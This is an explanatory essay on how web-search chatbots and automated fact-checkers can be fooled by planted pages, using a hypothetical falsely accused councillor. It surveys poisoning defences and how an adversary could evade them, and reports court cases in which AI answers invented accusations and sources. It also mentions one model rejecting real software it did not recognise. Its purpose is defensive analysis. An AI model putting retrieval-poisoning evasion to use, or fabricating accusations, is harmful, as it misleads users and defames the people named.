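People who believe a rumour may ask a chatbot about it differently from people who doubt it. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested whether this changes the sources the chatbot cites. They put 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked to four assistants, asking about each claim in six ways, three as a fact-checker and three as a believer looking for confirmation. They then looked up the cited sites in a database of media ratings.

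| Assistant | Low-credibility sources cited to fact-checkers | Low-credibility sources cited to believers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Perplexity | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. The study measured sources and not whether the assistant agreed with the user, so believers may still have received different answers.

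The low percentages are only partly reassuring. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, so 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network. When Qwen Chat cited a low-credibility source, about 60% of the factual statements in its answer relied on such sources.

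Vykopal and colleagues also left unrated sites out of these percentages. A new website in a small town has no rating, so the three sites accusing the councillor wouldn't have counted as low-credibility sources even if a chatbot had cited nothing else. Of the study's five topics, local claims had the lowest share of statements supported by credible sources for all four assistants, at only 53% to 67%.

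### Before and after a fact check

For most of these claims, a fact check was already on the web. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact tested what happens before one exists. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their article on it, and again afterwards. In August they reported 39 major errors from the first five months. They didn't report how many questions they had asked, so an error rate can't be calculated.

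Most of the errors concerned images and videos, not written accusations, but a few were closer to the councillor's case. One answer from a Gemini model included the false claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Another answer included the false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, with links to fake news articles as evidence.

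Fact checks often helped. Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected their answers about Hopkins and a fake picture of burning ambulances. Every model that had accepted a fake photograph of a broken aircraft window also changed its answer. But two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated picture of the Earth, and Grok still accepted a fake video of a protest. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

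Some of these changes may be due to chance, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini's repeated answers about whether a false claim was true differed about 17% of the time. The corrections that cited Full Fact are better evidence, since those models must have found the article.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. Both objections are fair. The second matters most for questions about pictures, because a model that can't open a link has to guess what it shows. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google tested the website after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the fact checks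 were already online, so the test doesn't show how the website would have answered before they were published.

Full Fact's results suggest that a published correction usually helps, as it did with the Apollo-9. But the councillor would first have to persuade a fact-checker to investigate a rumour that few people outside her town have heard.

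## Defences and what they cost

The councillor's enemy succeeds if a search returns the pages he planted, the model treats them as reliable and no honest page outweighs them. A developer can try to stop him at each of these points. Researchers have tested most of the available defences on trivia, news or political statements, so applying the results to accusations is an inference. Every defence also risks discarding an honest report that looks like a planted one.

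### Reading only checked material

The strictest defence replaces the open web with a collection that somebody has already checked. DeVerna and colleagues built one by having GPT-3.5 summarise about 24,000 fact-checking articles from PolitiFact's archive. They then gave each model the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning to the claim. According to Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the best setup reached a macro F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries.

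The test was easier than it sounds because the models mostly had to match a claim to an existing verdict and repeat it. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim being tested was among the six closest 98% of the time. The models could also answer "not enough information", but every test claim had its own article in the collection, so the scores don't measure how often they would give that answer about a claim the collection didn't cover.

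The councillor's enemy can't add a page to PolitiFact's archive, so a checker that reads only that archive should report that it has no information about the bribe, even if the bribe is real. A broader collection could include newspapers and court records, but DeVerna and colleagues point out that it would require continuous updates and a way to handle conflicting evidence. The enemy could also get his story into the collection if one of the newspapers repeated it.

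### Rating the sources

A less strict checker reads everything but trusts some sites more than others. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025, *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection*) built an agent on GPT-4o that looks up each site in a list of 2,847 rated sources. Established news organisations, universities and government agencies are in the top tier, regional publications and specialist trade sources in the middle, and unverified websites, social media posts and anonymous sources at the bottom. When two pieces of evidence conflict, the agent keeps the one with the higher rating.

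Without the ratings, the agent's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 87.3% on a set of news articles and from 65.7% to 63.7% on a set of political statements. Removing web search lowered accuracy more, by 3.6 and 4.2 points. The ratings might matter more against planted pages, which these tests didn't include.

The three sites accusing the councillor would probably be in the bottom tier. But the agent's rule for conflicts helps her only if a better-rated page contradicts them, and there may be none. In that case the agent would have to abstain because its evidence is weak, and the models tested so far seldom abstain. Cui and colleagues also scored the diversity of the evidence in the agent's reports, but they gave 0.2 points for each relevant item up to a maximum of 1, so five relevant pages from one author would earn full marks.

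The same rule could hurt an honest accuser. Suppose a clerk anonymously publishes proof that the council covered up a payment, and the council denies it. The agent would keep the denial because it comes from a government body and the accusation comes from an anonymous source.

### Searching for the opposite of the claim

A query about a bribe tends to bring up pages that allege one. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, tried to balance the results by also searching for the negation of each claim. A language model wrote the negation, and the system searched Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for both versions. It then removed overlapping sentences, ranked the rest by similarity to the original claim, and gave the top ones to a model for a verdict.

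With Google, the extra search raised accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons across five models and four sets of claims. On AVeriTeC, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. Results with the other two sources were more mixed. For example, one model's accuracy on AVeriTeC fell from 37.9% to 34.0% with Wikipedia.

Some of the system's negations didn't contradict the original claims. It turned "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" into "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", although both could be true. It also turned a claim that low birth weight causes 5% of perinatal deaths into a claim that 95% have other causes, which means the same thing.

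Even a perfect negation may not help the councillor. A search for "the councillor did not take a bribe" uses almost the same words as a search for the accusation, so it would probably return her enemy's pages again. The negated search would help if the town's standards office had cleared her but its finding ranked too low for the original search to return it.

Drawing on more collections does not guarantee a better verdict either. When Biswas and Uzuner tested five models on a set of political statements, the models were right 38% to 42% of the time with Google alone, but only 29% to 32% with all three sources. They planted no evidence, so honest but less relevant material probably caused the drop.

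### Removing copies and tracing their origin

Once the pages have arrived, the checker can look for copies. A standard method, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, splits each text into short overlapping runs of words and calculates

resemblance = runs found in both texts / runs found in either text

The sentences "The builder paid the councillor £5,000 on 3 May" and "On 3 May the councillor received £5,000 from the builder" describe the same payment but share only one run of three words, "on 3 May". The first sentence contains seven such runs and the second contains eight, so their resemblance is 1/14, or about 7%, whereas a verbatim copy would score 100%. A filter set to catch near-identical text would keep both sentences. Reworded copies exploited this weakness in the polymorphic Sybil benchmark.

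*Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) describes a way to detect reuse in heavily rewritten text. A language model can store a text in fewer bits if it is better at predicting the next word. The method measures how much a suspected source helps:

gain = bits needed for the text alone − bits needed for the text given the source

A large gain suggests that the writer used the source. According to the paper, this works on test collections of text that language models had rewritten, but the score is evidence of reuse and doesn't prove where a text came from.

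The councillor's enemy could probably get around copy detection by giving a chatbot the same list of invented claims three times and asking for a new article each time. The articles would then share little except the claims, as would honest articles by reporters who had seen the same bank statement. Even if the method does show that one site copied another, the checker still doesn't know whether the original was true.

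### Filtering by similarity

Other filters assume that planted text differs from honest text in some measurable way. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (November 2026). They had a language model write five false sentences for each of about 11,700 claims from two datasets. The sentences contradicted true claims, supported false ones and pushed mixed ones to an extreme. The planted sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence in one dataset and 7.4% in the other.

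The researchers' filter, GLAD, takes the 20 sentences that a search returns for a claim and discards the ten most suspicious. A sentence looks suspicious if its meaning is far from that of the other 19, if its vocabulary is far from that of the largest group of sentences, or if it belongs to a small group.

The table compares GLAD with two earlier filters. Each range covers two search models, and the scores are macro F1.

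| Filter | RAWFC (three verdict labels) | LIAR-RAW (six verdict labels) | Planted sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted sentences, no filter | 0.556–0.574 | 0.266–0.271 | – |
| Planted sentences, no filter | 0.519–0.533 | 0.133–0.140 | – |
| RAGDefender | 0.507–0.533 | 0.137–0.151 | 27–38% |
| TrustRAG | 0.545–0.563 | 0.201–0.226 | 54–72% |
| GLAD | 0.563–0.570 | 0.236–0.239 | 70–86% |

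Each of the three filters kept ten of 20 sentences, so discarding sentences at random would have removed about half of the planted ones. RAGDefender removed a smaller share than that, although its developers had reported 94% detection against cruder attacks. GLAD clearly did better than chance and restored most of the lost accuracy. It did not measurably change accuracy when no sentences were planted.

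However, we can infer little about the resident's chatbot from these results. Qazi and colleagues planted the false sentences only in a small verification model's training evidence, and the evidence at test time was clean. The experiment therefore shows that bad training evidence produces a bad checker and that GLAD can limit the damage, but it didn't test whether GLAD protects a checker whose search has just returned three fake articles. The attacker also didn't try to evade the filter, and the researchers suggest that one who knew about GLAD could copy the vocabulary of the genuine evidence.

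A more basic problem is that GLAD assumes the largest group is genuine. In a data void, the largest group may be the planted one, and GLAD would then be more likely to discard the councillor's denial. RAGDefender instead looks for planted text in the densest group. That could catch the three fake sites, but it could also discard honest coverage of a real scandal. A filter can't tell from the similarity of the pages whether the largest group is planted or genuine.

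### Signs of a shared owner

A human investigator would look for signs outside the text, such as who registered the sites and when the stories appeared. The table shows how hard some of these signs are to fake. These ratings are inferences from how websites work, not experimental results.

| Sign | How an adversary can fake or hide it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording, design and bylines | Ask a chatbot for three versions | Minutes of work |
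| Publication date on the page | Type in any date | None |
| Stories spread over several weeks | Wait before publishing the next one | Patience |
| Owner's name in the domain register | Use a privacy service | Very little money |
| Separate hosting, advertising and visitor-tracking accounts | Open a new account for each site | Some care |
| Old domain with a history | Buy one that has expired | Some money |
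| First appearance in an independent web archive | Publish early, since an outside record is hard to backdate | Planning |
| Named reporter and publisher whom the accused could sue | Recruit real people who accept the risk | High |
| Document that a bank, court or council confirms | Deceive or corrupt the institution | High |

Carlini and colleagues (2024), cited by Qazi and colleagues, found that an attacker could plant material in widely used training datasets for less than $60, partly by exploiting expired domains.

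A shared advertising account is good evidence that two sites have the same owner, but separate accounts are poor evidence that they don't. These checks therefore catch only careless adversaries. They can also make honest outlets look like an adversary's network. Local newspapers with the same owner often share a design and a visitor-tracking account, and they may publish the same agency story within minutes of each other.

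### Counting groups of reports

After finding these links, a checker can group related pages and count each group once. With the illustrative figures used earlier, three independent reports raise the probability of a bribe from 1% to 56%, while one report raises it to 5%. A checker that fails to group the three fake sites therefore gives an invented bribe a probability of 56% instead of 5%, while one that wrongly groups three honest reporters discards nearly all of their evidence. Shao and colleagues told models to use one report per source and found that this strict rule helps only when the extra reports add no evidence.

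Grouping also gives a guilty councillor a way to attack a true story. Her friends could copy the reporter's article onto a dozen junk sites to make it look like part of a controlled network. A checker that judged the group by its worst member would then distrust the reporter too. The checker could avoid this by judging the earliest page separately, but it would need a reliable outside record of publication dates.

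### Judging each page separately

Some defences limit how much influence any one page can have, without trying to identify the planted ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each page alone, or from small groups of pages, and the answers are then combined. A planted page can spoil the answer drawn from it or its group, but it can't change how the model reads the remaining pages.

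For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote, and pages that don't help can answer "I don't know". Suppose the honest pages give *s* votes to the right answer and *w* votes to the most popular wrong one. Then *m* planted pages can't change the result if

*s* − *w* > *m*

This guarantee holds whatever the planted pages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The table applies it to ten search results.

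| Search results | Votes for the planted answer | Votes for the right answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 planted page, 9 honest pages with the answer | 1 | 9 | Guaranteed correct |
| 4 planted pages, 6 honest pages with the answer | 4 | 6 | Guaranteed correct |
| 5 planted pages, 5 honest pages with the answer | 5 | 5 | No guarantee |
| 3 planted pages, 7 honest pages that don't address the question | 3 | 0 | Planted answer wins |

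The guarantee therefore covers at most four planted pages out of ten. With four, at least five of the six honest pages must give the right answer and none may give a wrong one. With one, two right answers are enough if no honest page is wrong. In the last row, which is the councillor's case, her enemy supplies 30% of the pages but all of the votes. The same problem probably made majority voting backfire against the ADMIT attack.

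No method that relies only on the pages can guarantee a correct verdict when most of them may be planted. Suppose six pages say the councillor took the money and four say she didn't. Her enemy may have planted the six, or she may have planted the four to hide a real bribe. As with Bara's copied and independent reports, the pages look the same either way, so any fixed rule is wrong in one case. To do better, the checker needs information from elsewhere, such as a trusted record or knowledge of who owns the sites.

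Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG mainly with one planted passage among ten. RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, but to only 26% to 38% of questions that needed a short written answer. In actual attacks, the planted answer appeared in 37% to 100% of responses without the defence and in at most 15% with it. When half of the ten passages were planted, the guarantees fell to zero. The main models tested were small and are now old, but the guarantee is calculated the same way for any model.

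One setting makes the method weaker in a data void. For written answers, a version of RobustRAG counts how many pages' answers contain each keyword and keeps the common ones. If *n* pages produced an answer, a keyword must appear in at least

min(0.2 × *n*, 3)

of those answers. When ten pages answer, a keyword needs two of them, so one planted page can't introduce a new word. When only three answer, the threshold is 0.6, and any word from a single page gets through. Xiang and colleagues lower the threshold so that a question with few answers doesn't lose all its keywords. That makes sense for trivia, but for an accusation it would be safer to abstain.

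RobustRAG lowered accuracy on short questions by at most seven percentage points when there was no attack, and took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The loss of accuracy could be larger for investigative reporting, where the proof is often spread over several documents. One page might show that the builder paid a consultancy, and another that the councillor's husband owns it. Neither page is evidence of a bribe on its own, so a model that reads them separately could miss a real one. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on questions that didn't require combining pages, and suggest splitting harder questions into parts.

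### Weighing both sides of a conflict

RobustRAG's voting gives each page equal weight. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a method designed for conflicting evidence, gives better evidence more weight. A language model labels each item as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant, then scores it from 0 to 1 on how directly it addresses the claim, how well the names, dates and numbers match, how reliable the source is and how much factual content it has. The item's quality score is the average of these four scores. CoVer adds up the quality scores on each side and picks the side with the higher total.

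This sum doesn't account for items that share an origin. Suppose the standards office publishes a finding that clears the councillor, and CoVer gives it a perfect score of 1. Her enemy's three pages get 0 for reliability but full marks for directness, matching details and content, so each scores 0.75. Together they outweigh the official finding by 2.25 to 1.

A later check in CoVer might still help her. Before confirming a claim, CoVer checks whether the supporting evidence establishes it directly, and rejects items that only quote a rumour or repeat a headline. This would work against a blog that writes "residents say she took money", but probably not against a page that states the date and amount as fact.

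The main test used 33,686 posts from the social network X that had conflicting notes written by users. CoVer's verdicts matched the users' consensus 86.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the best competing method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Users' ratings can also be wrong, and coordinated groups can manipulate them.

CoVer's drawback shows in a less prominent figure, its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on supported and refuted posts. This measure corrects for the mix of labels. About 81% of the posts were labelled "refuted", so a checker could otherwise score well by rejecting nearly everything. CoVer's balanced accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 76.1% for the competing method, which gives the model background information about each source. If the test posts had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, these figures imply the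 following success rates.

| Method | Supported posts judged correctly | Refuted posts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CoVer | about 30% | about 99% |
| Competing method with source information | about 65% | about 87% |

CoVer was very good at rejecting false posts, but it also rejected about 70% of the supported ones, partly because its rules count ties and insufficient evidence as "refuted". Under those rules, an unproven accusation would be labelled false.

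### Strict source lists and little-known honest sources

A true accusation can look much like a planted one when it first appears. Suppose a former planning officer knows that the councillor took the money. She tells a local blogger, who publishes the story under a pseudonym on a new website because he fears a lawsuit. The story has one anonymous source, no coverage elsewhere and no public record to support it. Most of the defences described here would count at least one of these facts against it. More cautious models have a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, rejected real software it didn't recognise.

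The case for a strict source list is that an adversary can publish a hundred pages in an afternoon but can't easily get a false story past the editors and lawyers of an established newspaper. With a list, the fact-checker also doesn't have to work out who owns a site or who copied whom. And a list reduces the incentive to plant accusations. If chatbots confirm stories from unknown websites, building such websites becomes worthwhile, so a lenient policy could increase the share of accusations that are false.

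A list of trusted sources limits whose accusations can count. In a town without an established newspaper, it's possible that no listed source will ever investigate the council, so a true story about it would remain unconfirmed. Ratings that favour official bodies are a particular problem when an official body is the one accused. The choice of sources can also have a political slant. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center reports that nearly 99% of the rated sources that OpenAI's search models cited were credible by NewsGuard's standards, but that the sources as a whole leaned left. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, their search tools or the available news coverage caused this.

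A list of trusted sources can also fail against planted accusations. If a short-staffed newspaper on the list repeats the adversary's story without checking it, the checker will treat the article as reliable. The list then makes the deception more convincing, because the checker gives that one article more weight than three unknown websites.

The harm done by a strict source list depends largely on what the checker answers when no listed source covers a story. An answer of "not established" lets the blogger look for more evidence and doesn't falsely confirm the accusation against the councillor. "Refuted" would be wrong, because a lack of coverage doesn't show that the story is false.

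A checker could also treat unlisted pages as leads rather than proof. If the blog names a company and a payment date, the checker can look for them in company filings, council minutes or court records. An honest local reporter could then be believed without being famous. The method would help less with a secret cash payment, which leaves no public record. It could also put the former planning officer at risk, because only a few people may have been able to leak the document that proves her story.

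## When an automated fact-checker should confirm an accusation

A checker that gives a verdict on the councillor can make two costly mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of confirming a false accusation and *M* the cost of withholding confirmation from a true one. If the accusation is true with probability *p*, confirming it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and withholding has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Confirming is cheaper only when

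*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a wrong confirmation is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal to confirm, the fact-checker should confirm an accusation only when its probability is above 90%. Four independent reports gave the bribe a probability of 86%, just below that threshold. In 100 such cases, confirming every accusation would produce 14 false confirmations, which are as bad as 14 × 9 = 126 wrong refusals. Withholding confirmation every time would produce 86 wrong refusals.

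Five independent reports would reach 97% and pass, but the resident can't be sure they are independent. With the same illustrative figures, five reports reach 90% only if the chance that one party controls them all is below about 1 in 40,000, which nobody could claim about five unfamiliar websites. Any other number of reports needs an even lower chance.

The ratio of nine is a moral judgement. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer gives a similar threshold, 10/11 or 91%. A parent choosing a childminder might consider it worse to miss a true accusation than to believe a false one, but they can turn a candidate down over a 20% chance that an accusation is true without a chatbot confirming it. People can set their own thresholds for acting if the checker gives them the evidence.

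A developer can't simply use the model's stated confidence as *p*, because the models in Shah and Ozgur's experiment stayed confident when a false article misled them. So the checker also needs rules about what kind of evidence counts.

The label "refuted" needs such a rule too. Before any search, the probability of the bribe was 1%, so a checker that used only probabilities could label every rumour of this kind "refuted" without reading anything. It should use that label only when it has found evidence against the claim, such as a finding by the town's standards office.

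### Private answers, published labels and automatic sanctions

The threshold for confirming an accusation rises when the harm from a wrong confirmation grows faster than the harm from withholding confirmation. A larger audience doesn't raise it by itself, because if a thousand readers multiply both harms by a thousand, the ratio stays the same. The ratios below are illustrations.

| Use of the verdict | *F* : *M* | Threshold |
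|---|---|---|
| Private answer to the resident | 9 : 1 | 90% |
| Label published beside the accusation | 19 : 1 | 95% |
| Automatic suspension of the councillor's account | 99 : 1 | 99% |

If a fact-checker publishes a "supported" label on an accusation against a councillor, the label stays attached to her name, and other sites and chatbots can cite it as another source. Withholding the label does less harm, because readers can still see the story and judge it for themselves. Suspending her automatically punishes her before she can reply, while holding off only delays the decision until a person looks at the case.

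Private answers can still do serious damage. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The state had never sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The councillor also can't correct a false accusation in a chatbot's answer to her neighbours if she never learns of it. Both are reasons not to set a much lower threshold for private answers.

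### What a verdict should separate

A single label hides how much the checker found. A verdict on an accusation should state separately whether pages make the accusation, whether independent sources confirm it, and whether primary evidence exists, such as a court record or a bank statement. A careless verdict on the councillor might read:

> The accusation is supported. Three outlets, including a local newspaper and a trade newsletter, report that the councillor took £5,000 from a builder before voting for his housing scheme.

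A careful one might read:

> The accusation that the councillor took money from a builder is not established. Three websites make it, but I couldn't find out who runs them, and they may share one source. Council minutes show that she voted for the builder's scheme, but not that anybody paid her. I found no court record, official finding or document showing a payment, though this doesn't prove the accusation false.

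The careful version leaves out the amount of the alleged payment, because a precise figure can make an unproven story seem better documented than it is. It also reports the confirmed vote separately from the unconfirmed payment, so that readers don't take the vote as evidence of the payment.

A court record doesn't always prove the accusation it is cited to support. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the businessman Sergii Grybniak of fraud and selling unregistered securities. A judge ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations for trial, and he then settled without admitting or denying the SEC's claims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on a law blog, reports that he has sued Google and X over AI answers which stated that federal courts had found him responsible for deception or fraud. If his account is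 right, the answers presented an allegation as a judgment. A fact-checker that cites a court document should therefore specify whether it is a charge, a settlement or a finding.

### Whether readers check the sources

Careful wording and links help only if people use them. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 Americans nine questions each, with answers from language models. Some answers were accurate, and others contained minor or major errors that the researchers had prompted the models to include. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and the third had to run a search. Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

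| Group | Accurate answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more sceptical of false answers, though they still rated minor errors above the middle of the scale. But about 91% of those results contained a correct answer, whereas the resident's search would bring up the three fake sites, which agree with the chatbot. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aslett and colleagues, whose title states that searching online to evaluate misinformation "can increase its perceived veracity". People who ran their own searches were also the most confident in their ratings, so checking might make the resident more certain of the bribe. That is an inference, because nobody planted results in the experiment.

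The experiment also doesn't show how often people check when nobody asks them to, because the participants either had search results in front of them or had to upload a screenshot of their search. Making errors easy to spot may also make a company's product less popular, since both groups with search results rated the language model slightly lower overall than the group without them.

### The sources that people and models choose

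Community Notes, the correction system on X, offers a way to compare the sources models cite with those people find useful. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note only after enough contributors with differing viewpoints rate it helpful. In *COMMUNITYFACT*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to turn such notes into 15,992 true or false claims about politics and finance in five languages. They then tested ten models on the most recent claims.

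Web search helped the most, raising Grok-4.3's macro F1 from 72 out of 100 with reasoning alone to 84. But the models often used different websites from the note writers. Singh and colleagues measured the overlap in websites on a scale from 0 to 1, first when the models searched freely and then when they also had the note's links.

| Model | Overlap, free search | Overlap, with the note's links | Change in macro F1 |
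|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.62 | 0.94 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.13 | 0.56 | +1.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.7 (not significant) |

For English claims, the note writers often cited established news outlets and official sites, such as those of the US Justice Department and Congress. Gemini's most frequent sources included Google search pages, YouTube and Reddit. Its low overlap may partly reflect how it reports sources, since a link to a search page doesn't identify the page that supplied the answer. Grok became more accurate while citing about 14 pages per claim instead of 22, so a longer list of links isn't a sign of a better check.

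The gains from the links are small, and they probably overstate what better source selection would achieve on a new claim because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, most of the checking is already done once a helpful note exists. Their benchmark also has no label for claims that nobody can verify, such as the one in the councillor's case.

When X users ask Grok to judge a claim in a public thread, its reply appears at once, while a Community Note has to wait for ratings from people of different politics. In July 2025, X began a pilot that let AI programs write notes too, but human raters still decide which ones appear. The wait makes a note a safer place for an accusation than a Grok reply. But the raters' agreement doesn't show that their sources are independent, since the councillor's supporters and opponents could all have read the same three websites.

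### Human review

A human reviewer can phone the councillor and the builder, ask the standards office whether it has a file, and ask the three sites who publishes them, which a search agent usually can't do. To keep the work manageable, the software could send the reviewer only the accusations it would otherwise confirm and leave the rest unconfirmed without review.

A reviewer who gets the model's summary and the same three links may just approve them. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, people resisted a false article at the top of the results far better than the models did, but they could also find true articles. The reviewer should therefore have to add evidence the model lacked, such as a document from an official body or the name of a site's owner. This takes time and may delay confirmation of a true story. The extra work can also help people who never see the original verdict, since Full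 Fact's before-and-after test found that chatbots often gave corrected answers once a fact check was online.

Some reviews will happen only after a complaint. In a German case from 2026, two Munich publishers objected to false claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Their lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced similar claims, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker reads the resulting judgment as suggesting that, after a complaint, a provider may have to check whether the sources support the AI's answer.

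A reviewer who checks only whether the cited sources support an accusation would catch one that the fact-checker made up, but not one that an adversary planted. If three fake sites report a bribe, for example, they do support a sentence about it, so the reviewer would find nothing wrong unless they also checked whether the sites are credible.

### Accusations that the AI invented

Most of the court cases so far concern invented or garbled accusations. The case most like the councillor's involved Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT said he had gone to prison over a bribery affair in which he had been the whistleblower. Milo and Wheeler (2026) report in *Who is to blame when AI defames?* that the dispute ended in early 2024 after corrections to ChatGPT's answers, so it produced no ruling.

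OpenAI won the first detailed decision on chatbot defamation, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the court held that a reasonable reader wouldn't take the answer as a statement of fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors. It also found that OpenAI hadn't been negligent, partly because an expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such mistakes.

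The activist Robby Starbuck has got further in his lawsuit against Google, though no court has found Google liable to him. He lists 22 AI statements, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record, and alleges that the AI also made up its sources. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss his Delaware case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At this stage, a Delaware plaintiff only has to describe facts that could possibly support a claim. Adams accepted, for now, an allegation based on the AI's statement that it had given falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users.

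Because Starbuck is a public figure, he will eventually have to prove "actual malice", meaning the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He says he sent Google's legal department two notices before the statements in the lawsuit appeared. Adams distinguished *Walters* because the court in that case had evidence about what the warnings said and who saw them, and she left the question of Google's warnings for later.

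The Munich publishers won an injunction against Google. Someone had searched for the company's name with the German word for "fraud scheme", a query that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview linked the publisher to fraud and subscription traps, apparently by confusing it with other companies. The regional court, LG München I (2026), held that AI Overviews are Google's own content and not mere search results. It banned the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

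The ban also covers the statement that there are "indications" of fraud by the publisher. Wording a suspicion vaguely therefore doesn't make it safe to pass on, which is another reason for a verdict to state exactly what the checker did and didn't find.

Google had argued that its AI label and links warned readers to check. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court rejected this, reasoning that casual readers have no reason to compare each claim with the links. The court assumed this without measuring how readers behave. The ruling is preliminary, and TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, citing Reuters, reports that Google plans to appeal.

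### Accusations that the AI repeated

Courts have given much less guidance on AI answers that repeat someone else's accusation. Grybniak's lawsuits are the closest cases, but they were newly filed in June 2026, and he complains that the answers overstated the contents of genuine documents. A chatbot that accurately summarised the three fake sites would raise a different legal question.

The reasoning in Munich only partly applies to that question. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the grounds were that the Overview used its own words, that it made claims found in no source, and that victims had no other remedy. A chatbot summarizing the fake sites would also use its own words, but the accusation would appear in all three sources. The councillor could also, in theory, sue the sites' owner, though that remedy might be worthless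 if the owner is hidden.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a view more favourable to search companies. Grünecker reports that the court treated AI search answers as summaries of other people's websites and declined to attribute them to the search company. The case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it doesn't settle how the court would treat an accusation of bribery.

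In the United States, the councillor would probably have to prove actual malice, because she holds public office. A letter from her would put the chatbot's maker on notice, but the company could reply that three apparently separate outlets supported the chatbot's answer. Fabricated agreement could therefore protect the company as well as mislead users. This is an inference from the rules on malice, and no court in these cases has ruled on it.

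### Whether a checker should ever confirm an accusation

An automated fact-checker could avoid the problem entirely by never confirming accusations against people. Agreement between unfamiliar sites can't reliably raise confidence in a claim above 90%, and the accused has no chance to respond before the answer appears. Refusing to confirm accusations would also remove much of the reward for planting them, as a strict source list would.

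A blanket refusal to confirm accusations shields real wrongdoers. If a court has convicted a councillor of bribery, a checker that answers "not established" misleads the voters who ask about her. The refusal also makes "not established" uninformative, because guilty and innocent people get the same answer.

A complete ban on confirming accusations would go too far, but agreement among several websites isn't enough to confirm one. A checker can confirm that a court convicted somebody if it finds the record on the court's own site and matches it to the right person. It then reports the conviction, which it can verify, instead of making its own finding of guilt.

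A true accusation is harder to handle when no official body has examined it, as with the local blogger's story based on a planning officer's evidence. The software should describe the accusation as unconfirmed, state what documents the blogger has published, and pass the case to a person if the verdict will appear as a public label. This will sometimes leave a corrupt councillor in office for longer. With *F* at nine times *M*, that delay is acceptable until somebody has checked the documents, but a reader who thinks unexposed corruption does more harm than a false accusation would set the threshold lower.
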